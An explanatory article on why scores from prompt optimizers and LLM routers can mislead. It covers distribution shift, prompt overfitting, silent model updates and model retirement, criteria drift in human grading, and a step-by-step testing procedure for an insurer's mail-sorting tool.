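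Singhal and colleagues found a similar split using GPT-5 as the judge. On six of nine tasks, PrefPO did about as well without labelled training examples as with them. But on a task about ambiguous pronouns, accuracy was 67.7% without the labels and 81.8% with them, and extra unlabelled examples made no difference. PrefPO apparently still used labelled examples to choose the final prompt, so this experiment tests how well the judge guides the search more than how well it selects the final prompt.

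Judges have also helped to train routers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) reports that RouteLLM, which chooses between a strong and a weak model, improved substantially when its developers added a judge's comparisons to the human votes in its training data. A judge model normally scores one of the tests, MT Bench, so that result is weaker evidence than a result from a test with an answer key.

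Wu and colleagues had ten volunteers compare 20 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. The answers in each pair came from two optimizers' prompts, and the volunteers didn't know which was which. The judge had given the two answers in each pair different scores, and on average 87% of the volunteers preferred the one it had scored higher.

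## What happens when the inputs or the models change after selection?

Suppose the insurer has correct labels and a large selection set, and a test on fresh messages confirms that the winning prompt sorts 92% of them correctly. The test measured accuracy only on mail the insurer had already received, using the model available at the time. Customers may later send a different mix of familiar messages, or new kinds of message. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used for selection and those the tool receives in use. The vendor may also change the model, sometimes without changing its name, but the term doesn't cover that. After any of these changes, the tool's record will still show 92%, even if the prompt's accuracy has fallen.

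### A new mix of familiar messages

Imagine a prompt that handles 95% of billing questions correctly but only 60% of refund requests, and suppose the insurer receives nothing else. While refund requests make up 10% of the mail, average accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

Then an error in the insurer's invoices brings a rush of refund requests, which grow to half of the mail:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

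The prompt is as good as before on each kind of message, but the share of mistakes has risen from 8.5% to 22.5%.

The new mix can also make the tool's choice wrong. Suppose a rival prompt handles 90% of billing questions and 85% of refund requests:

| Refund requests in the mail | Winning prompt | Rival prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

The optimizer was right to reject the rival when it ran. Once refund requests exceed a sixth of the mail, the rival is better.

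A developer who has kept the accuracy for each kind of message can recalculate the average for any mix, but the result may be very rough. If 10% of fifty messages are refund requests, there are only five refund requests. If the model gets three of those five right, its true accuracy on refund requests could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The forecast for a mailbox that is half refund requests would then range from about 55% to 95%.

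### Prompts that collect narrow rules

Recalculating the average doesn't help with a kind of message that was missing from the selection set, because the developer has no measured accuracy for it. Garg and Sagtani's router, for instance, was trained on written instructions and did badly on medical questions. A prompt can also do badly on new kinds of messages if its rules fit only the examples they were derived from.

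Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study this problem under the name "prompt distributional overfitting". They first define a gap:

Δ = average error on the new inputs − average error on the training examples

By one definition, a prompt overfits when optimization lowers its error on the training examples but widens the gap between that error and its error on new inputs. A prompt that overfits in this sense can still do better on new inputs than it did before. If the training error falls from 20% to 10% and the error on new inputs falls from 50% to 48%, the gap grows from 30 to 38 percentage points.

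They blame prompts that grow longer as they fill up with narrow rules. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule is to list every item before giving the total. A narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables. They combine length and narrowness in one measure:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

Scope runs from 0 to 1 and describes how widely a rule applies. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20, and a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 280. Software can count tokens but can't measure scope directly, so the formula is mainly a guide.

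The TextReg optimizer starts from the same kind of written criticism as TextGrad. An LLM sorts each criticism into a general rule, a fix for one case or a matter of style, and TextReg keeps only the general rules. It gives more weight to rules that keep coming up. After each rewrite, TextReg checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% and asks an LLM whether the prompt's rules have become narrower. If either is true, the next rewrite has to shorten or generalize the prompt.

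Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven. One kind asks for the order of the objects, and the other asks where each object ends up after a series of swaps. This table follows the prompts through 12 rounds, with accuracy on the seven-object puzzles averaged over both kinds and two small models:

| Round | TextGrad, tokens | TextGrad, accuracy | TextReg, tokens | TextReg, accuracy |
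|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41 | 42.0% | 41 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0% | 135 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3% | 139 | 48.6% |
| 9 | 289 | 43.2% | 152 | 48.1% |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8% | 160 | 47.0% |

Prompt length alone doesn't explain these results. At round 3, TextGrad's prompt was already six times its original length, but its accuracy was slightly higher than at the start. A third optimizer, REVOLVE, ended with a prompt of only 131 tokens, but its accuracy was 43.9%, well below TextReg's.

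A developer comparing prompts on held-out familiar puzzles would reasonably have picked TextGrad over TextReg, even though TextReg's prompts did better on harder puzzles. On unused three-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored 92.2% and 89.8% on the two kinds, and TextReg's scored 91.5% and 86.0%. On the harder puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored about 7 points lower than TextReg's, averaged over four test models.

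Some of that advantage came from extra computation, because TextReg made about twice as many calls to the model that writes the prompts. With a similar budget, TextGrad could try eight rewrites per round and keep the one that best followed the criticism, and the difference shrank to about 2 points. The difference was also only 1 to 2 points on a larger model with 32 billion parameters. The main test changed both the puzzles and the models, because none of its four models had run the prompts during optimization. In a smaller test, the same model ran the prompts during optimization and testing, and TextReg still scored higher on the seven-object swapping puzzles, by 50.8% to 47.6%.

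### Random test items and whole new categories

Whether a test can reveal such a loss depends on how testers divide their data. A random split puts every category of request in both the selection data and the test data, so the test includes no new categories. Testers can simulate the arrival of a new kind of request by holding out whole categories for the test.

Safety routers try to send each request to the model least likely to produce something harmful. Testers usually compare such a router with the best single model, which they can choose in advance from training data or with hindsight from the test results. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares these two methods, and the router's result against the best single model depends on which one testers use.

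Suppose model A produces harmful output on 10% of requests about privacy and 30% of requests about weapons, and model B does so on 20% of both. A company that has seen only privacy requests picks A. When weapons requests arrive, A's rate of harmful output is 10 percentage points higher than that of B, the model the company would have picked with hindsight. If the requests had been split at random, the training data would have included both categories, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

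Bhatti and Vaddina measured this extra harm using published results for 44 models on 393 requests from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. The requests fall into seven categories, and an output counted as harmful if either of two judge models labeled it harmful. The extra harm can't be negative, since no model beats the hindsight choice on the test results, so only its size is informative. For pools of two models, it averaged 0.3 points under random splits and 4.5 points when whole categories were held out. For the full pool of 44, the corresponding figures were 3.0 and 11.3 points.

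With two models, the choice made in advance was wrong in 6% of cases under random splits, and a wrong choice lost 4 points on average. With categories held out, it was wrong in 21% of cases, and a wrong choice lost 20 points.

The router, which predicts from a request's text how likely each model is to produce harm, also did worse on new categories of requests. Under random splits, it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On categories absent from its training data, the figure was 65%. The random split let the router use what it had learned about each category. That is legitimate if a company's future requests will come from the same categories, but this knowledge doesn't help with a new category.

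When the data was split at random, the router did less harm on average than the single model chosen with hindsight. When categories were held out, it did more harm than the hindsight choice and typically tied with the model chosen in advance. It tied because it often sent every request to that model, as it did in 91.5% of cases in one set of tests with two-model pools.

The size of the effect varies a great deal between benchmarks. The table gives the extra harm, in points, for two-model pools on seven sets of safety tests:

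| Benchmark | Random split | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, harmful requests | 0.26 | 4.54 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| HELM, XSTest | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| HELM, simple safety tests | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| XSTest, human labels | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the first three rows passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and the HELM result is far higher than the rest. The HELM result also depends heavily on one category, copyright requests. In a related calculation, leaving them out cut the difference between the two methods from 4.1 points to 1.1.

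Bhatti and Vaddina recorded their predictions in their own log, without an outside timestamp, and several failed. They expected at least 2 points of extra harm on AIR-Bench and found 0.53. They expected more extra harm where models' safety rankings changed more from group to group, but found almost no relationship. On a general routing benchmark, which measures accuracy instead of harm, they predicted that holding out whole datasets would cause at least a fivefold increase in the accuracy lost by choosing a model in advance. The loss grew 8.2-fold for pools of two models and 7.0-fold for pools of three, but only 4.8-fold for five and 1.4-fold for twenty. These failures mean that a developer can't estimate the danger of a new category from someone else's benchmark.

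### A router that mostly kept its accuracy

A router can work well on unfamiliar questions if they resemble the ones it trained on. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that passes each request to an open model and records that model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the request. A small network then uses the activations to predict how likely each model in the pool is to answer correctly. The router uses the open model only to help make the choice, so the pool can include models whose internals only their vendors can inspect.

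They tested it with nine models in the pool. For a mild shift, they trained the router on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on 3,503 questions about the humanities and social sciences. For a severe one, they removed every question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level problems, from the training data and tested the router on 1,225 of them. In each case they compared it with a router whose training data included the missing subjects. The table also shows three of the five rival routers, which work from the text of the request:

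| Router | Humanities, trained without → with | Change | Last Exam, trained without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based | 88.15% → 88.90% | −0.74 | 32.90% → 44.33% | −11.43 |
| Separate predictor per model | 86.53% → 86.93% | −0.40 | 12.82% → 39.02% | −26.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.36% → 85.78% | −0.43 | 23.43% → 29.80% | −6.37 |
| GraphRouter | 85.61% → 91.29% | −5.68 | 32.90% → 49.96% | −17.06 |

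The "change" is the accuracy a router loses when it is trained without those subjects. The paper calls the activation-based router's loss of 0.74 points the smallest of any router, but its own results show that two others lost less. Those two were less accurate to begin with, and the activation-based router was still the most accurate of the group on the humanities questions.

GraphRouter did best on both tests when its training covered the subject, so a developer who compared routers under those conditions would have picked it. Without that training, it fell behind on the humanities and only tied on the research-level problems.

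The study may overstate the losses, because the comparison routers were probably trained on many of the test questions. Its standard split reserves 15% of its 14,469 questions for testing. That is about 2,170 questions, fewer than the 3,503 in the humanities alone. Training on a question gives a router an advantage that it would not have on new mail.

Varshney and colleagues say they designed the router for related subjects and don't guarantee that it will work on radically different requests or with a pool of models it wasn't trained on.

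### When the model changes behind the prompt

The model that sorts an insurer's mail can change while the mail stays the same. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) documented this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* for five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, all released within 18 months. They counted each move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update, for a total of ten. They ran four prompts for detecting toxic text on two datasets, 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions among programmers.

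Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons, and in 33 it fell by more than five points. In 11 of the 20 combinations of update and dataset, accuracy rose with some prompts and fell with others. The best prompt for the old model was not always the best for the new one. On the online comments, the longest prompt, which explained what counts as toxic, had been the most accurate with four models in a row. With the newest model, it was 8.7 points less accurate than a short prompt with two worked examples.

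Developers could miss some of these changes. The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred first to a version from March 2023 and then to one from June. That switch lowered accuracy on the online comments from 76.7% to 67.1% for the simplest prompt and raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% for the prompt with worked examples. A developer who used the general name would have gotten different results even though the prompt and the model name in the log stayed the same.

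A higher average again hid new errors. In 29 of the 33 comparisons where accuracy rose, the new model misclassified at least one text that the old model had classified correctly. Random variation explains only some of these errors. For 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer all 20 times that Ma and colleagues repeated the request.

The effect of a model update can depend on the mix of inputs. One update lowered accuracy on the programmers' discussions by 16.8 points on average and raised it on the online comments by 11.8. Toxic texts made up 42.5% of the discussions but only 4.1% of the comments. Both results would follow if the new model was less likely to label texts toxic, since it would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more abuse. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method caused the changes, and such a method could have made the model label fewer texts toxic.

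These models are old, and the tests used short prompts for one task. The tests show that an update can change how prompts rank, but newer models may react less to such differences in wording.

### Taking an old prompt to a new model

A developer can avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version of a model, but vendors eventually withdraw those versions. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that these withdrawals have forced their company, Verint, to move its products to new models about once a year. One product answers questions for customer-service staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. When its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was due for withdrawal, the researchers tested 11 replacements.

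Two of the 11 models couldn't reliably produce the structured output that the product needs. A third could do so only after the team added examples to the prompt. Otherwise, the old prompt worked well. On the company's own test questions, eight of the nine remaining models were estimated to answer more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, by 0.6 to 12.8 points. The ninth, Amazon's Nova Micro, was 9.3 points worse.

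The team then tried to improve the prompt for one replacement, Nova 2 Lite. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the old prompt, and the share of the company's questions that the model declined to answer:

| Prompt | Company questions | HotpotQA | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | – | – | 2.1% |
| Rewritten by Amazon's optimizer | +2.5 | −3.3 | 1.1% |
| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 | −0.5 | 7.5% |
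| MIPROv2, scored by a judge model | +6.6 | −2.2 | 6.4% |
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 | +1.7 | 7.4% |
| Request for evidence added | +2.0 | 0.0 | 6.4% |

MIPROv2's gains on the company's questions look impressive, and their margins of error exclude zero. The gains didn't recur on HotpotQA, even though the optimizer had tuned the prompts on examples from it. Ordinary overfitting would do the opposite, producing gains on HotpotQA that didn't carry over to the company's questions. Casey and colleagues point out that the new prompts reduced errors on the company's questions partly by making the system decline to answer more often, which they consider better than a confident wrong answer. They concluded that the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well" and that the new ones needed more testing.

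The old prompt had been in use for two years and told the model to answer only from supplied documents, in a fixed format. Such instructions may transfer to a new model better than a phrase that an optimizer found by trial and error. Gong and colleagues' tuned prompt and settings, for example, improved one DeepSeek model's results but worsened its successor's. When Lesort and colleagues moved optimized chess prompts from one model to another, results improved for 31 of 49 pairs of models and worsened for 16.

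*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that running the optimizer again on the new model can quickly overwrite instructions the prompt depends on if the edits respond only to the new model's errors. Its method therefore also collects feedback on what already works and keeps the new prompt close to the old one. Moving to a new model can also take a long time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio's first move took a couple of months, and that a move still took a couple of weeks once the company had a fixed procedure and a set of tests.

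### A pool that no longer matches its test

A router adds another way for an old score to go out of date, because the score depends on every model in the pool and on how much of the mail each one gets:

accuracy = Σₘ (share of messages sent to model m) × (accuracy of model m on those messages)

Suppose the insurer tests its router in June. By September, the vendor has replaced the cheap model with a newer one, and the router trusts the newcomer with more of the mail:

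| Model | June, share | June, accuracy | September, share | September, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cheap model | 70% | 90% | removed | – |
| New cheap model | – | – | 80% | 85% |
| Expensive model | 30% | 94% | 20% | 94% |
| **All messages** | | **91.2%** | | **86.8%** |

Suppose an insurer uses a router to choose which model sorts each customer message, and one model sorted 70% of the messages in a June test. If the router's pool changes, a model the insurer has never tested could replace that one entirely, even though the insurer's prompt, its software and the messages its customers send have stayed the same. Microsoft's update to its router's default pool could have put a developer in this position.

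For simplicity, the table keeps the expensive model's accuracy at 94%. In practice, it could change even if the vendor didn't change the model, because the router now sends it different messages. If the new model takes the easier messages, the expensive model is left with the harder ones and its accuracy falls. In a router such as HyDRA, which rates each model relative to the rest of the pool, adding a model can also change how the router divides messages among the existing models.

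The insurer's prompt is another problem if an optimizer tuned it on the old cheap model, because the new model, which now gets 80% of the mail, wasn't used to choose it. The developer could correct the June score for a new mix of billing questions and refund requests by adjusting their shares, but can't do the same for a new model, because June's results contain none of its answers.

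## Would manual choice or better checks expose the failures?

A developer could respond to these problems by writing the prompt by hand. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, recommend starting that way. They argue that an optimizer improves the score on a metric somebody has already chosen, so it can reduce known failures but can't discover new ones. People discover new failures by reading outputs and noting what is wrong. Writing a prompt also forces developers to work out what they want. Husain and Shankar recommend saving optimizers for the final improvements, after the developer has built a good set of tests.

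Suppose one of the insurer's customers reports a leak and, in the same message, gives a new bank account number. The correct label and the model's answer are both "new claims", so the metric counts the answer as right. A claims handler who reads the message will notice that billing won't receive the account number. A search over prompts can't find this problem, because every prompt that leads the model to answer "new claims" gets full marks.

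Optimizers can find failure patterns that the developer hadn't noticed. GEPA, for example, has a model critique wrong answers, which may reveal such patterns. The agents in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) work out what kinds of problems a model gets wrong before they write any prompts, and they keep notes on which edits help or harm which examples. In one run, the agent's final choice was a prompt it had never scored on the validation set. That prompt got 52.0% on a 150-example test, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of about four examples. But such an agent still relies on the metric, so it is unlikely to re-examine an answer that the metric counts as right.

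Sometimes the labels are the problem. In *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experienced doctors reviewed the labels on lung cancer reports and found them more cautious than normal clinical practice. One report described a 47 mm mass that had possibly invaded an artery. The doctors put the tumour in the most advanced category, T4, but the label was T2b, based on size alone. An optimizer that scores prompts against these labels would favour ones that answer T2b here.

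### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals decide what counts as a good output. Most worked on a prompt for extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen wrote automatic checks and searched for those that matched their grades.

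The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to extract the name without the symbol.

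This supports Husain and Shankar's advice to read outputs before fixing a metric. It also shows a weakness of choosing by hand. If the insurer's developer becomes more lenient while grading, the tenth prompt may beat the first only because the standard has changed. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the output was bad. A developer can avoid this drift by settling the criteria, then regrading every prompt's outputs in mixed order. The study was too small to show how often drift changes which prompt wins.

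People also tend to judge from very few outputs. The two participants who chose to grade outputs before setting any criteria looked at five to ten first. Another participant later said the tool should make everyone look at 20. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which inexperienced users gave up on potentially good prompts after a single failure.

Manual work often leaves a poor record too, with less information than an optimizer keeps when its logging is turned on. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 931 commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program's code, and found that only 204 of their messages mentioned the change to a prompt. Most of those gave little detail. The old wording survives in the project's history, but a later developer may not be able to tell why someone changed it or which examples they tried.

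### Prompts written by people and by optimizers

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparisons under identical conditions remain limited, and the existing ones often give one side an advantage.

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared prompts for judge models at Nubank, a digital bank. The judges check conversations between customers and a support agent. This table gives their accuracy on held-out conversations:

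| What the judge checks | Always giving the commonest answer | Brief manual prompt | Prompt from GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of card delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

On the second task, the manual prompt did worse than a rule that ignores the conversation. But the test had only about 27 conversations, and GEPA's lead over the simple rule was only three conversations. The manual prompts were also brief starting points, while GEPA received written explanations from three analysts who had read and labelled every conversation. Its success therefore depended partly on the kind of reading that Husain and Shankar recommend.

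*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more serious manual attempt. The researchers expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines, using guidelines from sessions in which people had agreed on how to label the data. The optimizer MIPRO expanded the same prompt to about 40 lines. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the manual prompt raised F1 by 0.06 and MIPRO's prompt raised it by 0.44. With Sonnet 3.7, the gains were 0.09 and 0.24. In Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode, however, the manual prompt raised F1 by 0.09 and MIPRO's by only 0.02.

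Yeh and colleagues entered two systems in a contest to stage lung cancers from 81 reports. One used a hand-designed prompt with worked examples, and the other used a prompt optimised with MIPROv2. The hand-designed system got every part of the stage right in 53 reports, and the MIPROv2 system did so in 51. The hand-designed system was better at judging whether the cancer had spread to distant sites, and the MIPROv2 system was better at assessing the tumour and the lymph nodes. The systems used different models, so the prompts may not explain the difference. In *The Prompt Report* (2024), a prompt from DSPy beat a human prompt engineer's on test data.

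All of these comparisons measure accuracy. The researchers did not ask the developers afterwards which kinds of input their prompt would get wrong, and we would need those answers to judge whether automation hides failures.

### Trust in earlier automatic tools

Research on older tools for automated machine learning comes closer. These tools train many small models on a table of data and rank them. *AutoDS* (2021) gave 30 professional data scientists up to half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease from 303 patients' records. Half wrote code, and the other half used an automatic tool.

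Seven of the 15 participants who wrote code made a mistake, such as testing the model on its training data or reporting the wrong measure, while none of the 15 who used the tool did. The tool's users also produced slightly better models, even compared with only the eight error-free manual ones. Yet they rated their confidence in the final model at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who wrote code. In this experiment, unwarranted trust was therefore more of a problem with manual work.

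The tool had an advantage partly because its users couldn't forget to split the data. Datadog's prompt optimizer leaves splitting off by default, so its users can forget to turn it on.

More information can increase trust without revealing whether a model works. In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), Drozdal, Dass and colleagues showed 20 students screenshots from an automatic tool that had built models for approving loans. With the basic screens, 17 said they wouldn't deploy any of the models. When the screens also included either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had transformed it, 16 said they would, though neither addition was evidence that the models made fewer mistakes.

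The students also ranked 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. They put performance scores first and how the tool had split the data 24th, even though they couldn't interpret a score without knowing the split. If prompt developers have the same priorities, a more detailed results page could make them more confident without making them better informed.

### Scoring the first and last prompts on unused messages

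The easiest check for an inflated gain is to compare the starting prompt with the winning prompt on messages that the search never used. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) points out that existing prompt optimizers deploy the highest-scoring prompt without a paired comparison against the original. It found no statistically significant gains from optimization on frontier reasoning models, so the original prompt may perform as well as the optimized one.

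Hu and Tang tested this check on loops that had selected prompts using 16 items. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. They also tried to correct the gains using only the loops' own logs, which requires no new examples. That removed most of the overstatement on average, but results for particular models and tasks were still off by as much as 8.5 points.

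An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small gain. The standard error of the difference between two prompts tested on the same n messages is

√((q − Δ²) / n),

where q is the share of messages on which one prompt is right and the other is wrong, and Δ is the difference in accuracy. When Δ is small, the formula gives these standard errors, in points:

| Unused messages | Prompts differ on 5% | Prompts differ on 20% |
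|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The developer should rely on a measured gain only if it is at least about twice the standard error. If the prompts give different results on 20% of messages, confirming a gain of 3 percentage points takes about 900 messages.

Suppose the insurer's new prompt fixes nine of 64 unused messages and breaks four. The gain is 7.8 points, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true change could plausibly be from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 19. If the prompt had fixed five messages and broken none, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 3.4, so the evidence of a real improvement would be much stronger.

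### Reading regressions and setting minimums

The same test also produces a list of regressions with no extra calls. The insurer's developer could read the four messages in a few minutes and would see if three of them were injury reports. Repeated runs can then confirm which regressions are real.

A list of randomly chosen messages will probably contain few rare cases, so the developer also needs a separate test for each kind of message where errors do serious harm. In Yeh and colleagues' contest, the training reports contained no examples of M1a, a category for certain kinds of spread within the chest. Both systems, one with a hand-designed prompt and the other with an optimized one, did worst on the rare categories, including M1a, even though their overall accuracy for distant spread was 84% to 89%.

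The insurer could require a minimum score on injury reports, but the test has to include enough of them. If a prompt sorts ten out of ten correctly, its true error rate could still be about 26%. If it sorts 60 out of 60 correctly, the error rate is probably below 5%. Injury reports make up 1% of the mail, so finding 60 at random would mean searching through about 6,000 messages. Starting from past injury claims and looking up the first message for each would be quicker, but would leave out any report that was misfiled and never became a claim.

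A strict minimum also rejects some good prompts. A prompt that handles 97% of injury reports correctly has only a 16% chance of getting all 60 right. The insurer might therefore accept one or two errors and have someone read them.

### Is the router better than chance, or than one model?

A router can reduce costs just by sending some requests to cheaper models, even if its choices are no better than random. LiteLLM, a vendor testing its own products, compared one of its routers with random assignment that sent the same number of requests to each model. The test used 300 requests and three Gemini models, and a judge model compared each answer with the most expensive model's answer. A win rate of 50% means that the answers were as good overall as the most expensive model's.

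| How the model was chosen | Cost | Win rate | Exact answers right, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most expensive | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Router based on meaning | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Router based on complexity rules | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Random assignment | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |
| Always the cheapest | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |

The router based on meaning beat random assignment by 7.7 points, more than the margin of error, at about the same cost. The router based on complexity rules beat random assignment by only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

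The bottom row is a baseline that always uses the cheapest model. It beat the complexity router at about a sixteenth of the cost. The complexity router sent most requests to the middle-priced model, which did worse than the cheapest one, and random assignment used the middle-priced model just as often.

The router based on meaning used a different mix of models, sending 38% of requests to the most expensive one. If it sent the rest to the cheapest, as the costs suggest, randomly assigning requests in the same proportions would give an expected win rate of 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 43.7% = 46.1%. The router's 46.8% is barely higher, so most of its advantage over LiteLLM's control could come from avoiding the middle model rather than from matching requests to models. A developer can test the matching by shuffling each router's own choices across requests.

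Once every model has answered the same test messages, these checks need no more model calls. With two models and 400 messages, the insurer makes 800 calls and can then calculate the results of any fixed or random assignment. The checks can show that a router isn't worth using, but to find out where it fails, the developer has to break the results down by type of message. LiteLLM's complexity router, for instance, sent 97% of chat requests to the cheapest model, which gave good enough answers to only half of them.

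### Testing on live traffic

Test sets go out of date, and developers may not think to include some kinds of message. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes how to test a router on current requests. The software copies a sample of live requests and sends the copies through the router, while customers still receive the usual model's answers. A judge model compares the two answers with their sources hidden. In the company's own trial, the router matched or beat the current model on 88.1% of 143 turns, and the judging cost $1.55, not including the cost of generating the extra answers.

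Comparing two answers can still hide a failure they share. LiteLLM therefore offers an optional grade from 1 to 5 for each answer. If both get 1, the router has matched the current model, but the customer still has a bad answer. Routing logs such as Copilot's can't show this. But the grades come from a judge model, which gave inconsistent verdicts on 32% of pairs in LiteLLM's router benchmark when the order of the answers was swapped.

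The insurer doesn't need a judge, because its prompts produce queue names and a program can find every message that the old and new prompts sort differently. Staff need to read only those messages. If the prompts differ on 5% of 2,000 messages, staff read 100. The 2,000 messages should include about 20 injury reports. If the old prompt files these correctly and the new one doesn't, all 20 will be among the 100.

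Gupta and colleagues also give each new version of an agent 1% of real traffic before increasing its share. This limits the damage from a bad version and can reveal problems that appear only when customers respond. But rare failures take longer to appear in a small share of traffic. If the insurer receives 10,000 messages a month, the new version will get 100 of them, including about one injury report.

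### Is there room for improvement?

A developer may be able to skip the search. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of optimized prompts did worse than the originals, and they propose a test to run before optimizing, which takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. The developer writes 10 to 20 different prompts and scores them on 20 held-out questions. The researchers consider optimization worth trying if the best prompt beats the original by more than 2 points. Otherwise, they advise keeping the original.

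In the paper's data, the check correctly separated the one task where optimization worked from the three where it didn't, but there were no other tasks to try it on. The paper recommends repeating the check whenever the model changes.

The threshold doesn't suit the insurer, because with 20 messages marked right or wrong, the smallest possible gain is 5 points. If a candidate is no better than the original but differs from it on about a fifth of messages, it has about a 40% chance of appearing at least 5 points better. The best of ten such candidates will therefore usually pass by luck. The insurer would need to use more messages, then retest the best candidate on new ones. Even then, the test can only show whether a search is likely to help and doesn't identify any particular failure.

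### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer's developer could combine these checks as follows. The estimates of money and time are based on 1 cent per call, 30 seconds to label or check a message, and a minute to study a message that the prompts classify differently.

| Step | What it can reveal | Calls | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read 100 outputs from the starting prompt, then settle the rules for each queue | Wrong labels, missing rules, problems the metric ignores | 100 | 50 minutes |
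| 2. Label 400 random recent messages and 60 past injury reports, and keep them out of the search | Nothing yet | 0 | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 3. Score the first and last prompts on the 400 and read the regressions | An inflated gain, common new errors | 800 | a few minutes |
| 4. Score both prompts on the 60 injury reports | New errors on a rare, serious kind of message | 120 | a few minutes |
| 5. Run the new prompt on 2,000 live messages and read those it sorts differently | New errors on kinds of message nobody thought to collect | 2,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
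| 6. Give the new prompt 5% of the mail, then more | Problems that appear only in use | none extra | monitoring |

The calls cost about $30, and staff spend between six and seven hours before the last step. The developer runs the search between the second and third steps and should save every prompt's marks. If the insurer uses a router, the third step should also include each model on its own and a shuffled version of the router's choices. A handwritten prompt should go through the same steps, because they don't depend on how the developer found the prompt.

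The developer should write down in advance what result would be good enough to ship. If the new prompt fails and the developer revises it, the 400 messages no longer count as held out, and the next version must be tested on newly labelled ones. The developer should also repeat the third and fourth steps whenever the vendor changes the model.

The procedure would still miss some failures. If both prompts misfile the same kind of message, the fifth step won't flag it. The 400 labelled messages might reveal the error, but if that kind makes up 0.5% of the mail, there is a 13% chance that none of them are of that kind. A new error that affects one message in 2,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the live test. If the staff who write the labels all misunderstand a rule, every score will count the same mistake as correct. A sample of this year's mail also can't include messages about a product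 that the insurer launches next year.

The insurer depends on people noticing these remaining failures after release. Staff who receive a misfiled message already have to forward it to the right queue, and with a button they could report the error in a second. The developer could then add these real failures to the next test. Staff would still not report a message that looks plausible in the wrong queue, such as a new injury that a handler mistakes for an update to an old claim.
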